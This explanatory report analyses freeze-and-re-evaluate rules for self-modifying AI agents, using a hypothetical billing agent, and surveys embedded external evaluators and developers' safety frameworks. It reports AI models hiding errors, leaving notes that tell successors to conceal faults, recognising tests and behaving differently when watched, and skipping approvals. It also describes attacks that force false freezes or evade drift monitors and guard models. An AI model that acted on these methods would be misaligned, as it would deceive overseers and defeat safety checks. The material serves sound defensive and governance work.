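$\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the billing agent's records look much the same whether its refunds are right or wrong, so that $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.1. A check based on those records that rejects only 5% of good changes must then accept at least 85% of bad ones. Thinking harder does not help the agent, because the records lack the information it needs. Outside evaluators do better only if they have evidence that the agent lacks, such as letters of complaint or payments that a bank reversed.

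### From frozen agent to new baseline

Suppose the billing agent has gone through 2,000 updates since its last accepted version when it freezes. To secure the evidence, the evaluators first copy its weights, prompts, memory, tools, code and activity logs to storage that the agent cannot write to. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should treat their logging tools as critical to security.

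Evaluators should test copies of the agent both with and without its notes, because a copy that starts with the notes in its memory also receives any instructions they contain. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found its model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors from the user.

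Next, the evaluators need to establish what changed by comparing every file with the baseline instead of asking the agent. If they can reproduce a fault, they can look for its cause by testing the version halfway between the baseline and the freeze, then repeating this in whichever half the fault first appeared. With 2,000 updates, this takes about 11 tests, provided that a single update caused the fault and every later version has it.

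Pu and colleagues propose paired continuations with matched budgets for evaluating changes to the procedure by which the agent revises itself. Evaluators could start two copies of the agent from the same state, let one improve itself by the old procedure and the other by the new, and compare the results.

The evaluators then rerun the original tests on both the frozen agent and the last accepted version. They need about 1,100 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 98% to 96% at the usual 5% significance level.

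The original tests predate the refund tool, so the evaluators also need new ones. They can use the logs to list all of the agent's new behaviors, then write test cases for each, including some in which the agent should refuse. They should write these without the agent's help and keep some unused for the next freeze.

A clean result lowers the probability of harm but does not bring it to zero. In the earlier detection example, 8.7% of alarms were real and re-evaluation found 80% of harmful changes. If the agent passes, and evaluators never fail a harmless agent, the probability that it is harmful falls to

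$$\frac{0.087 \times 0.2}{0.087 \times 0.2 + 0.913} \approx 1.9\%$$

When the possible loss is 100 times the cost of a freeze, a freeze is worthwhile if the probability that a fault remains is above 1.25%. That probability is about 2% here, so a second round of testing would still be worthwhile. If that round independently finds 80% of the remaining faults, the probability drops to about 0.4%. The second round has to use different methods, because the same tests would miss the same faults.

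If the evaluators accept the agent, they store a copy as the new baseline, together with the test results, the settings and the range of use they approve. For example, they might allow refunds only up to 50 dollars. They also recalibrate the alarm for the new version.

Pu and colleagues cite a survey that found limited evidence on systems that were repaired and then allowed to resume adapting. A cautious evaluator could restart self-modification in stages, with perhaps ten updates a day in the first week instead of 100, and replay the refund cases after each.

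### The Two-Gate rule

Evaluators could make part of this decision by formula. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) propose a rule that a change must meet two conditions. The validation gate requires the error on held-back cases to fall by a set margin. The capacity gate requires the new version to stay within a fixed family of possible versions whose capacity is below a cap.

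Capacity here means the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "approve refunds below $x$ dollars" have dimension 1. They can approve or reject any single refund, but none can approve the larger of two refunds and reject the smaller. An agent that may write a separate exception for every customer has no such limit. It can fit any past record perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence of how it will treat the next customer.

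The validation gate accepts a change only if

$$\hat{R}_V(\text{new}) \leq \hat{R}_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau), \qquad \varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where

- $\hat{R}_V$ is the error rate on $n$ validation cases;
- $K$ is the cap on capacity;
- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails;
- $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having;
- $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap between measured error and true error $R$ for every version in the family (the formula leaves out a constant factor).

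The guarantee follows in one line:

$$R(\text{new}) \leq \hat{R}_V(\text{new}) + \varepsilon \leq \hat{R}_V(\text{old}) - \varepsilon - \tau \leq R(\text{old}) - \tau$$

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, however many changes the agent makes. Wang and colleagues also show that, given enough training data, the final version comes close to the best one in its class. No such guarantee can hold for every distribution of cases if the family of versions the agent can reach has unlimited capacity.

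This requires a great deal of data. With $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the missing constant set to 1, a validation set of 1,300 cases gives $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so the measured error would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points. With 130,000 cases, a fall of just over 2 points is enough. Large language models have far more capacity than the model in this example, and the standard bounds for them are usually too loose to use.

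The guarantee also assumes that cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the same one the agent will meet in service. Refund requests violate this assumption because a faulty product brings hundreds of related complaints in one week, and customers who hear that the agent pays quickly will send it different claims. If the agent froze because it left its validated conditions, the assumption may well have failed already.

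Even a perfect guarantee of learning would ensure only that the agent gets better at whatever the error rate measures, not that it is aligned. If the company counts a refund as correct whenever the customer does not complain, the agent can lower its error rate by overpaying everyone. An average can also hide rare disasters. If the agent sends one payment in 10,000 to a fraudster, its error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, which a small gain elsewhere can outweigh. An agent with a harmful goal could pass both gates as long as it did its measured work well.

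Wang and colleagues add that the gates work only if the agent cannot weaken them. If an agent can edit its own gate, it needs a second gate to check those edits, and then a third to protect the second. They do not claim to solve this regress. A freeze rule stops it in practice by putting someone outside the system in control of the gate, although outsiders also make mistakes.

### Why a passed test can mislead

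An agent may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In Scale AI's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That*, an account of experiments from 2025, the testers gave Claude Opus 4 invented emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The model noted in its reasoning, unprompted, that the situation looked like a test. It did so again after the testers changed the names of the company and the people. It stopped mentioning a test only after several more revisions, which added unrelated emails and made the incriminating ones subtler. Even then, it may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

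The problem has persisted since Opus 4, which is now an old model. Apollo Research tests whether AI models work covertly against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. The same collaboration found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for.

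Suppose a harmful agent skips a required approval in 2% of cases, unless it recognises the case as a test. If it recognises none of 200 test cases, evaluators have a 98% chance of seeing at least one violation. If it recognises 95% of them, the chance falls to 18%, and evaluators would need about 4,000 cases to get back to 98%. In the earlier detection example, a detection rate of 18% raises the loss needed to justify a freeze from 14 to 64 times the cost of the freeze.

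Evaluators can test a frozen agent by mixing recorded customer cases, which are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, into the ordinary work it still does. They can also look for misconduct in records from before the freeze, when the agent had less reason to think anyone was testing it.

Tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If a faulty agent has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and its developers may submit a slightly altered version after each failure, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 65%. Feedback may make this worse. When Guo and colleagues showed the models their scores on the hidden games, the average for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro dropped from 35.1 to 12.7, although its runs varied enormously and two other models did about as well as before. Under the Two-Gate rule, evaluators may reuse a validation set many times only if they fixed the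 family of versions and the thresholds before looking at it.

To repair a frozen agent, developers need to know what went wrong, but once they train the agent on the failed cases, those cases are useless as tests. Evaluators can describe the type of fault, hand over a few examples, and keep the rest for retesting.

Evaluators are also slow. METR published its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, roughly two to three months after the report. In that time, the billing agent would make more than 5,000 updates. Nobody's work was on hold during these reviews, so evaluators could perhaps move faster in an emergency. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get too little time, access and information, which makes their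 results less rigorous.

AI systems do not yet seem able to take over designing the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes an exercise in which models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A freeze helps in one respect, because it keeps the system under review unchanged until the evaluators finish.

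### Evaluators inside the companies

External re-evaluation requires access to logs, internal versions and staff that AI companies used to withhold from outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. The results so far are the best available evidence on whether outsiders can get the access they need.

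Anthropic moved first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

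METR is the only evaluator at this level. Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers narrow investigations that evaluators may publish only with the company's approval. Anthropic compares the top tier to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, uses the same comparison to criticize the company in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them, whereas regulators choose the inspectors for banks.

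Redactions can leave the public with a verdict it cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said the study was separate from the September commitment, so it is not a direct test of the new terms.

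OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or oversight. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can see internal model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as far as each evaluation requires.

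Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

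In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also quotes a condition that would matter in a re-evaluation, under which Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In a separate essay, Mowshowitz writes that neither company is giving the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

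The criticism seems fair, especially of OpenAI, but even limited access has produced results. METR lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, one at Anthropic in early 2026 and one at OpenAI later that year. Both found vulnerabilities that METR describes as novel. For a freeze rule, timing and authority may be bigger problems than access. The OpenAI pilots have planned subjects and durations, whereas a freeze can happen on any day and needs an answer soon. The published terms cover what evaluators may see and say, but do not give them the power to keep a model out of service.

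### Who decides, and what happens without a verdict

The company that runs the billing agent loses money every day the freeze lasts, so it is biased toward restarting, even though it is outside the agent and could in principle test it and lift the freeze itself. An independent evaluator has the opposite bias, since people will blame it for a bad restart but not for a long delay. One way to balance the two is for both to agree on the criteria before any freeze occurs. The evaluator then decides whether the agent meets them, and the company may restart the agent only if it does, but doesn't have to. For systems that could harm many people outside the company, a public authority with the necessary technical staff would be a better judge than an evaluator the company chose.

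Sometimes the evaluator will reach no verdict because the tests are inconclusive, its money runs out, or it and the company are still arguing about access. If the agent stays frozen until somebody approves it, a faulty agent can't return to service just because nobody finished the evaluation. But the freeze could then last indefinitely, and a company that expects to wait for months may avoid the rule, for example by declaring the next version a new product.

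An automatic restart after, say, 30 days would remove most of the rule's force. A company that wanted a restart could get one by handing over records slowly. The delay might not even be deliberate, since disputes over confidentiality can easily take a month. The agent could also affect the outcome by leaving logs too long and tangled for anyone to review in time, though the rule is supposed to give it no influence over the decision to restart.

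A deadline can be useful if it triggers something other than approval. After 14 days without a verdict, for instance, the case could go to a second evaluator at the company's expense. Running the last accepted version in the meantime reduces the pressure to release the suspect one. If the old version can no longer do the work, people will have to take over the most urgent tasks. That makes a long freeze expensive, which gives anyone who can cause or prolong one power over the company.

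## Freezes set off on purpose

If a system stops whenever it detects signs of a change in itself, anyone who can produce those signs can stop it. The billing agent reads customers' messages, keeps notes on them and writes tools to deal with them, so even a stranger who emails it has some influence on how it changes. The earlier error rates were calculated as if false alarms were accidental, but an attacker can cause them repeatedly and choose when they happen.

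### Who gains from a freeze

An outside attacker probably wants money. A fraudster could freeze the agent on the busiest day of the year, leaving a few tired employees to approve every refund, and slip false claims in among the real ones. If the company restores the last accepted version, the fraudster may exploit a weakness that a later update had fixed. An extortionist only has to convince the company that the freezes will continue until it pays.

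A competitor that sets off a freeze gains time, because its own agent keeps improving while the frozen one waits for evaluators. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes a similar motive. When two competitors analyse the same data stream, one could plant false data in it to damage the other's system.

Customers and employees have less to gain from a freeze but better access. If the agent would reject a customer's claim, a freeze gets the customer a hearing from a person instead. An employee might want to protect a job or delay a release. An engineer who believes the agent is dangerous but cannot persuade the managers might even fake the evidence with good intentions. Insiders are especially hard to stop because they may know the threshold and the test cases.

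Another AI system might trigger a freeze because it competes with the billing agent for work, or because it would benefit from disabling an agent that checks its output. *Who's the Mole?* (2025), a study of malicious agents in cooperating groups, includes one that overwhelms the others with lengthy analysis and keeps calling for more verification. Such calls are hard to refuse under a freeze rule because a careful agent would make them too.

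### Freezing a system at a chosen moment

No one seems to have published a test of an attack that triggers a self-initiated freeze. The nearest evidence comes from safety filters, drift detectors and web-browsing agents. An attack would not need a high success rate to do damage, because one false alarm could freeze an agent for weeks, while a filter that wrongly blocks one request can handle the next one normally.

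Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short pieces of text that make a filter reject harmless requests. This is a denial-of-service attack, which keeps legitimate users from a service. On Llama Guard 3, a filter model with public weights, about 30 characters blocked over 97% of requests when the attacker could read the weights and add the text at a fixed place in every request. With the text at random places, the rate was 82% to 84%. Attackers who could only send queries blocked about 86% with text at a fixed place, but only 13% to 16% on GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Text built for Llama Guard 3 also blocked 65.8% of requests on its predecessor, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o.

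An insider who can tamper with training data has another way to set off a freeze. After fine-tuning on 20 planted examples, GPT-3.5 rejected 78% of harmless requests that contained an innocent-looking trigger sentence, and GPT-4o rejected 12.5%.

These results suggested that better models would largely solve the problem. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) still lists attacks through safeguards among three prominent kinds of denial of service, and later work gives less reason for optimism. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the odd strings with plausible documents that make a harmless question look risky to answer, and planted one per question in the collection that a system searches before it replies. Even after a filter screened the new documents for hidden instructions, nine models refused an average of 62.1% of the questions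 they could otherwise answer. Without that filter, documents developed on Llama-3-8B, a small model, blocked answers to 83.3% of one question set on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to different models using similar criteria for refusing. A false but believable account of a danger might likewise set off a freeze detector that relies on a language model to decide whether a change looks dangerous.

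The experiments in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, by Lee, Kim and Park (2025), come closest to making an agent stop itself. As a defense, they placed text on web pages to halt agents that were carrying out harmful tasks, but the text also stopped agents doing legitimate work. A GPT-5.2 agent completed 78.66% of its harmless tasks on pages without the stopping text, and between 0.80% and 48.39% on pages with it, depending on which of four texts was used. The researchers made sure that agents encountered the text and ran each condition only once, so rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

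The effect also varied widely between models. Among harmful tasks that a model had not already refused, the texts immediately stopped GPT-5.2 in 46.2% of cases on average, and Gemma4 in 8.9%. Telling Grok-4.3 in advance to ignore stop messages on web pages cut one text's success rate from 71% to 31%. In the experiment, this instruction made a malicious agent harder to stop. An honest operator could use it as a partial defence, but the agent might then ignore some true warnings.

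### Wearing down the operators

An attacker can cause many false alarms instead of timing a single freeze, until the company raises the threshold or switches the rule off. Even a patient and rational company may do this, because each planted alarm makes every alarm weaker evidence of a real problem.

With the billing agent's stricter detector, two thirds of alarms were real, and a freeze was worthwhile once the possible loss $L$ was about twice the cost $C$. If an attacker adds one false alarm every 10 active days, and the company cannot tell it from the others, only about 7% of alarms are real and $L$ has to exceed about 18 times $C$. A company for which $L$ is 10 times $C$ should have frozen the agent at every alarm before the attack, but by the same calculation it should now ignore every alarm, which lets real harmful changes through.

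Making the detector less sensitive to manipulation can be just as damaging. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing remedies on the filters they attacked. Both weakened the attack, but the filters then caught less than 30% of truly unsafe requests.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, show how an attack can make a safeguard look like the problem. They studied guard models, which review each action before an agent takes it, and planted text that led these models to reason at enormous length. In one test, an agent worked through ten tasks on a shopping site:

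| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 |
| Attack, no time limit on the guard | 4 of 10 |
| Attack, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, action blocked after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 |

The agent completed the most tasks when the guard's silence counted as approval, although in one of those runs it submitted a payment that the guard had not reviewed. With ten tasks, a difference of one task means little. Still, a manager who watched only the completion rate would have no reason to bring the guard back.

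False alarms also take up investigators' time. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that fake changes use up an expert's time and budget even when the expert recognises them as fakes. In one of the systems that Zhou and colleagues tested, several agents shared a guard. A planted text kept the guard busy with one agent for over 12 minutes, and the others had to wait about two minutes each. Outside evaluators would also be shared, so an attack on one company's agent could delay the re-evaluation of another's.

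### Moving the baseline

An attacker may instead try to prevent an alarm when the system has changed. They might feed the billing agent slightly stranger claims each week until the monitor classifies bad refunds as normal. This simple version fails if only outside evaluators can change the baseline, but an attacker who knows how the monitor samples behaviour may still find a way to avoid detection.

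Most drift detectors compare average behaviour in a recent window of time with the average in a reference window. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out which changes such a detector can never see, even with unlimited data. Let $f(t)$ be the share of behaviour at time $t$ that follows a new pattern. The change stays hidden if

$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f(t)\,dt$$

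for every pair of windows $W_1$ and $W_2$ that the detector compares. Suppose the monitor compares each seven-day period with the one before, and the agent has skipped approvals every Friday since monitoring began. Both periods always contain one Friday, so their averages match. A fixed reference from the accepted version would reveal the skipped approvals, unless unusually careful work on other days brought the average back to its old level.

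In simulations, one repeating change escaped a detector with a fixed reference of 100 readings, but a detector with a reference of 150 readings caught it. A company can make this attack harder by running detectors with several reference lengths at once, because a change then has to escape all of them, though the extra comparisons will usually cause more accidental alarms.

Slow poisoning has limits in practice. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on detectors that keep retraining on incoming signals, by feeding them signals that moved in steps from the normal one towards the attacker's. Small attacks succeeded, but larger ones set off an alert, either on the poisoned input or on a clean sample kept for validation. For the billing agent, refund cases that outsiders cannot alter would serve as the clean sample.

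An attacker can also obscure a real change with false data that points the other way. Korycki and Krawczyk corrupted 5% to 25% of the labels in 12 data streams, and in a second experiment inserted up to 100 blocks of coherent false data. They measured the accuracy of a classifier that relearned when a drift detector signalled a change. With five standard detectors, accuracy often approached chance as the share of corrupted labels rose, and the coherent blocks pushed it below chance. With the researchers' own detector, which learns what the stream normally looks like, accuracy fell much less. Their summary score is hard to interpret because its formula measures loss but they treat high values as good. The accuracy curves are better evidence, though they do not show how many false alarms each detector raised.

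### Defences and their price

An obvious defence is to freeze only when independent detectors agree. Suppose each detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 95% of harmful changes. If the rule requires both of two detectors to fire, the rates multiply:

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001, \qquad 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$$

False alarms fall to 0.01%, but detection falls to about 90%. At 100 updates a day, the billing agent would have a false alarm every 100 days instead of every day. If 1 update in 10,000 is harmful, the share of alarms that are real rises from about 1% to 47%. The price is that the company misses twice as many harmful changes. Other ways of combining detectors also change what an attacker has to do:

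| Rule for freezing | False alarms | Harmful changes caught | To force a freeze, trigger | To hide a change, silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 95% | that one | that one |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 90% | both | either one |
| Either of two | 2% | 99.75% | either one | both |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 99% | any two | any two |

Two of three looks best, but the company has to build and maintain a third detector that is independent of the others.

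The multiplication is valid only if the detectors' errors are unrelated, and an attacker who can influence both detectors can make them err together. Suppose a customer sends one message a day that affects one update, and half of these messages set off both detectors. The agent then has a false freeze about once every two days of activity, some 50 times as often as calculated. The agreement rule still causes the company to miss 10% of harmful changes, and it gives no protection from this attacker.

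Using models from different companies may not make detectors independent, because the documents of Li and colleagues carried over well from one model to another. Running several checks on the same text is not enough either. Zhou and colleagues tested a guard that makes three separate checks of each action, but all three read the same screen contents, so one planted passage reached them all. The review took 179 seconds instead of 12, although the experimenters also had to force the model to keep writing past its usual stopping point. For the billing agent, one detector could compare its code and tools with the accepted version while another looked at payments that banks had reversed, so that an attacker would need to influence two very different kinds of record.

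Freezes are even harder to set off on purpose if outsiders can't easily affect the signals directly. The company could keep customers' messages away from the detector and rely on replayed refund cases, a record of tool edits and a count of unapproved changes. But it would then miss faults that show up only in live conversations. Outsiders could also still affect the detector indirectly, since a flood of unusual claims could lead the agent to write many new notes and raise the count of unapproved changes.

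A quick check, like the one-hour halt suggested earlier, can keep most false alarms from becoming long freezes. Drift detectors often similarly have a warning level below the level that counts as drift. In the earlier example, an alarm every 10 active days, each followed by a 14-day freeze, left the agent free to modify itself only 42% of the time. If a one-hour check clears nine in ten false alarms, that rises to about 87%. But if the check also wrongly clears 5% of real alarms, a detector that catches 95% of harmful changes triggers a full freeze for only 90% of them.

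An attacker may try to stall the first check, as in the shopping experiment. Zhou and colleagues argue that any fixed time limit forces the defender to choose between allowing the action and blocking it, which are both bad options. Under a freeze rule, the company can instead block self-modification until the check finishes and let the agent continue work its testers have already approved. The attacker can still delay improvements this way, but does not stop the service or get a new tool through without review.

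The company can also freeze only the part that seems affected. If the alarm concerns the refund tool, the agent might lose that tool but keep updating how it sends invoices. This reduces the damage from a false alarm, but the fault may lie in memory that both tasks use. An attacker could also exploit a partial freeze by blocking updates to the fraud check alone, so that payments continue while the check falls behind new kinds of fraud.

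A tested fallback version reduces what an attacker gains from forcing a freeze, because essential refunds continue. The company has to keep that version working, fix its known weaknesses and test each fix. Otherwise the fraudster who forced the freeze faces an older system that is easier to defraud.

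## Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

Since 2023, the larger AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how a company will test its models for severe risks and when it will hold them back. The main frameworks contain triggers that reopen evaluation or stop work, but no rule under which a model freezes its own development. OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. These frameworks and pauses are the closest thing so far to a trial of the freeze rule.

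### Three kinds of trigger

A capability trigger is met when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon. The developer defines the threshold in advance and tests new models against it. These tests can detect a jump in ability, but the billing agent could use the abilities it already has to start paying refunds without approval, while staying far below any such threshold.

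A schedule trigger goes off after a set amount of time, training or computing power, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Until February 2026, for example, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment once a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up.

A system cannot delay a scheduled re-evaluation by hiding its drift, but harmful updates can remain in place between evaluations. If the billing agent makes 100 updates a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the chance of at least one harmful update is about 60% over three months and 84% over six. On a six-month schedule, a harmful update would remain in place for three months on average, while the agent made about 9,000 more updates. By comparison, the running-sum detector described earlier needed about 100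 updates to detect a fairly large change.

A regression trigger applies when a new version or its safeguards score worse than the last accepted version. It is the trigger most similar to the freeze rule because both compare the system with a baseline. No current framework seems to use the term, and the clauses that resemble it are weak.

Statistical noise may be one reason. If a developer runs 50 independent safety tests on each version, and each test has a 5% chance of falsely showing a decline, 92% of versions with no real decline will look worse on at least one test. Cutting the chance to 0.1% per test lowers that figure to about 5%, but the developer then needs more than twice as many test cases to detect the same real decline.

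### What the current frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, relies mainly on reports. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify those dangers. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, but the clause does not require it to stop using the model in the meantime.

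The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, relies on capability triggers. If a model reaches the High level for a severe risk, OpenAI does not release it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, since OpenAI can decide for itself what counts as sufficient.

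In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework contains the clause closest to the idea of validated conditions. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. For models under the EU's AI Act, it carries out a new assessment if it has good grounds to think something has materially undermined those reasons. For instance, further training may have changed the model's capabilities, or new integrations in OpenAI's own systems may have raised the risk.

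Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes version 3.0, which has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Once a model reaches a level, Google releases it only if an internal governance body accepts the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

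Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk for each model, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must base the tiers on capabilities but may add propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. A developer could therefore set a tier for how often a model exceeds its instructions, which would be much closer to a test of alignment than a capability threshold is. Signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or the tools a model can use.

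| Framework | What reopens evaluation | What stops | Who decides | What lets work go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Three to six months; a much more capable release; a riskier internal model | Nothing automatically; development and release if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Where the delay applies, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
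| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Signs that a model has reached High or Critical | Release at High; at Critical, also development without safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A change that undermines the last risk judgement; a check every six months | Release | OpenAI | Further safeguards that bring the risk to an acceptable level |
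| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Tests for critical capability levels | Release, and under some conditions development | Governance bodies inside Google | An adequate safety case |
| EU Code of Practice | A change that undermines the last risk judgement; trigger points such as time or compute | Development, release or use, if the risk is unacceptable | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | A judgement that the risk is acceptable |

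OpenAI's grounds for a new assessment include integrations, which partly addresses the complaint in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that developers reassess mainly after training. These grounds would still be of little help with the billing agent, because OpenAI may never learn about the tools that a customer's agent writes for itself. The six-monthly check also has a gap, because OpenAI can leave its report on a model unchanged if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. A review of capabilities alone could miss the decline in safety that Zhao and colleagues found in agents with growing memories.

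In all five texts, the developer makes the decision itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board, only when their case rests largely on the risks that other developers create anyway. Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report but can't block the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases.

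Policies across the wider field look similar. Of the twelve in METR's comparison, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six do both (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and only Cohere's does neither. Nine have provisions on when or how often to evaluate. METR's count dates from December 2025 and uses an older version of Anthropic's policy, so whether Anthropic still belongs among the eight with conditions for halting development depends on how one counts its newer, conditional commitments.

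### A threshold met without a halt

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of its own capability thresholds, but this triggered very little. The threshold, which concerns automated research, is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding standard. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of $3 \times 3 = 9$. At double the pace, two such years fit into one, and the gain is $9 \times 9 = 81$.

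*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

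The trigger may also have gone off late. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But they find it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, almost four months before the announcement. Even with extensive access to private data, they could not make a stronger claim. A threshold is a poor trigger for a system that changes every day if even well-informed people can't tell to within a few months when it was crossed.

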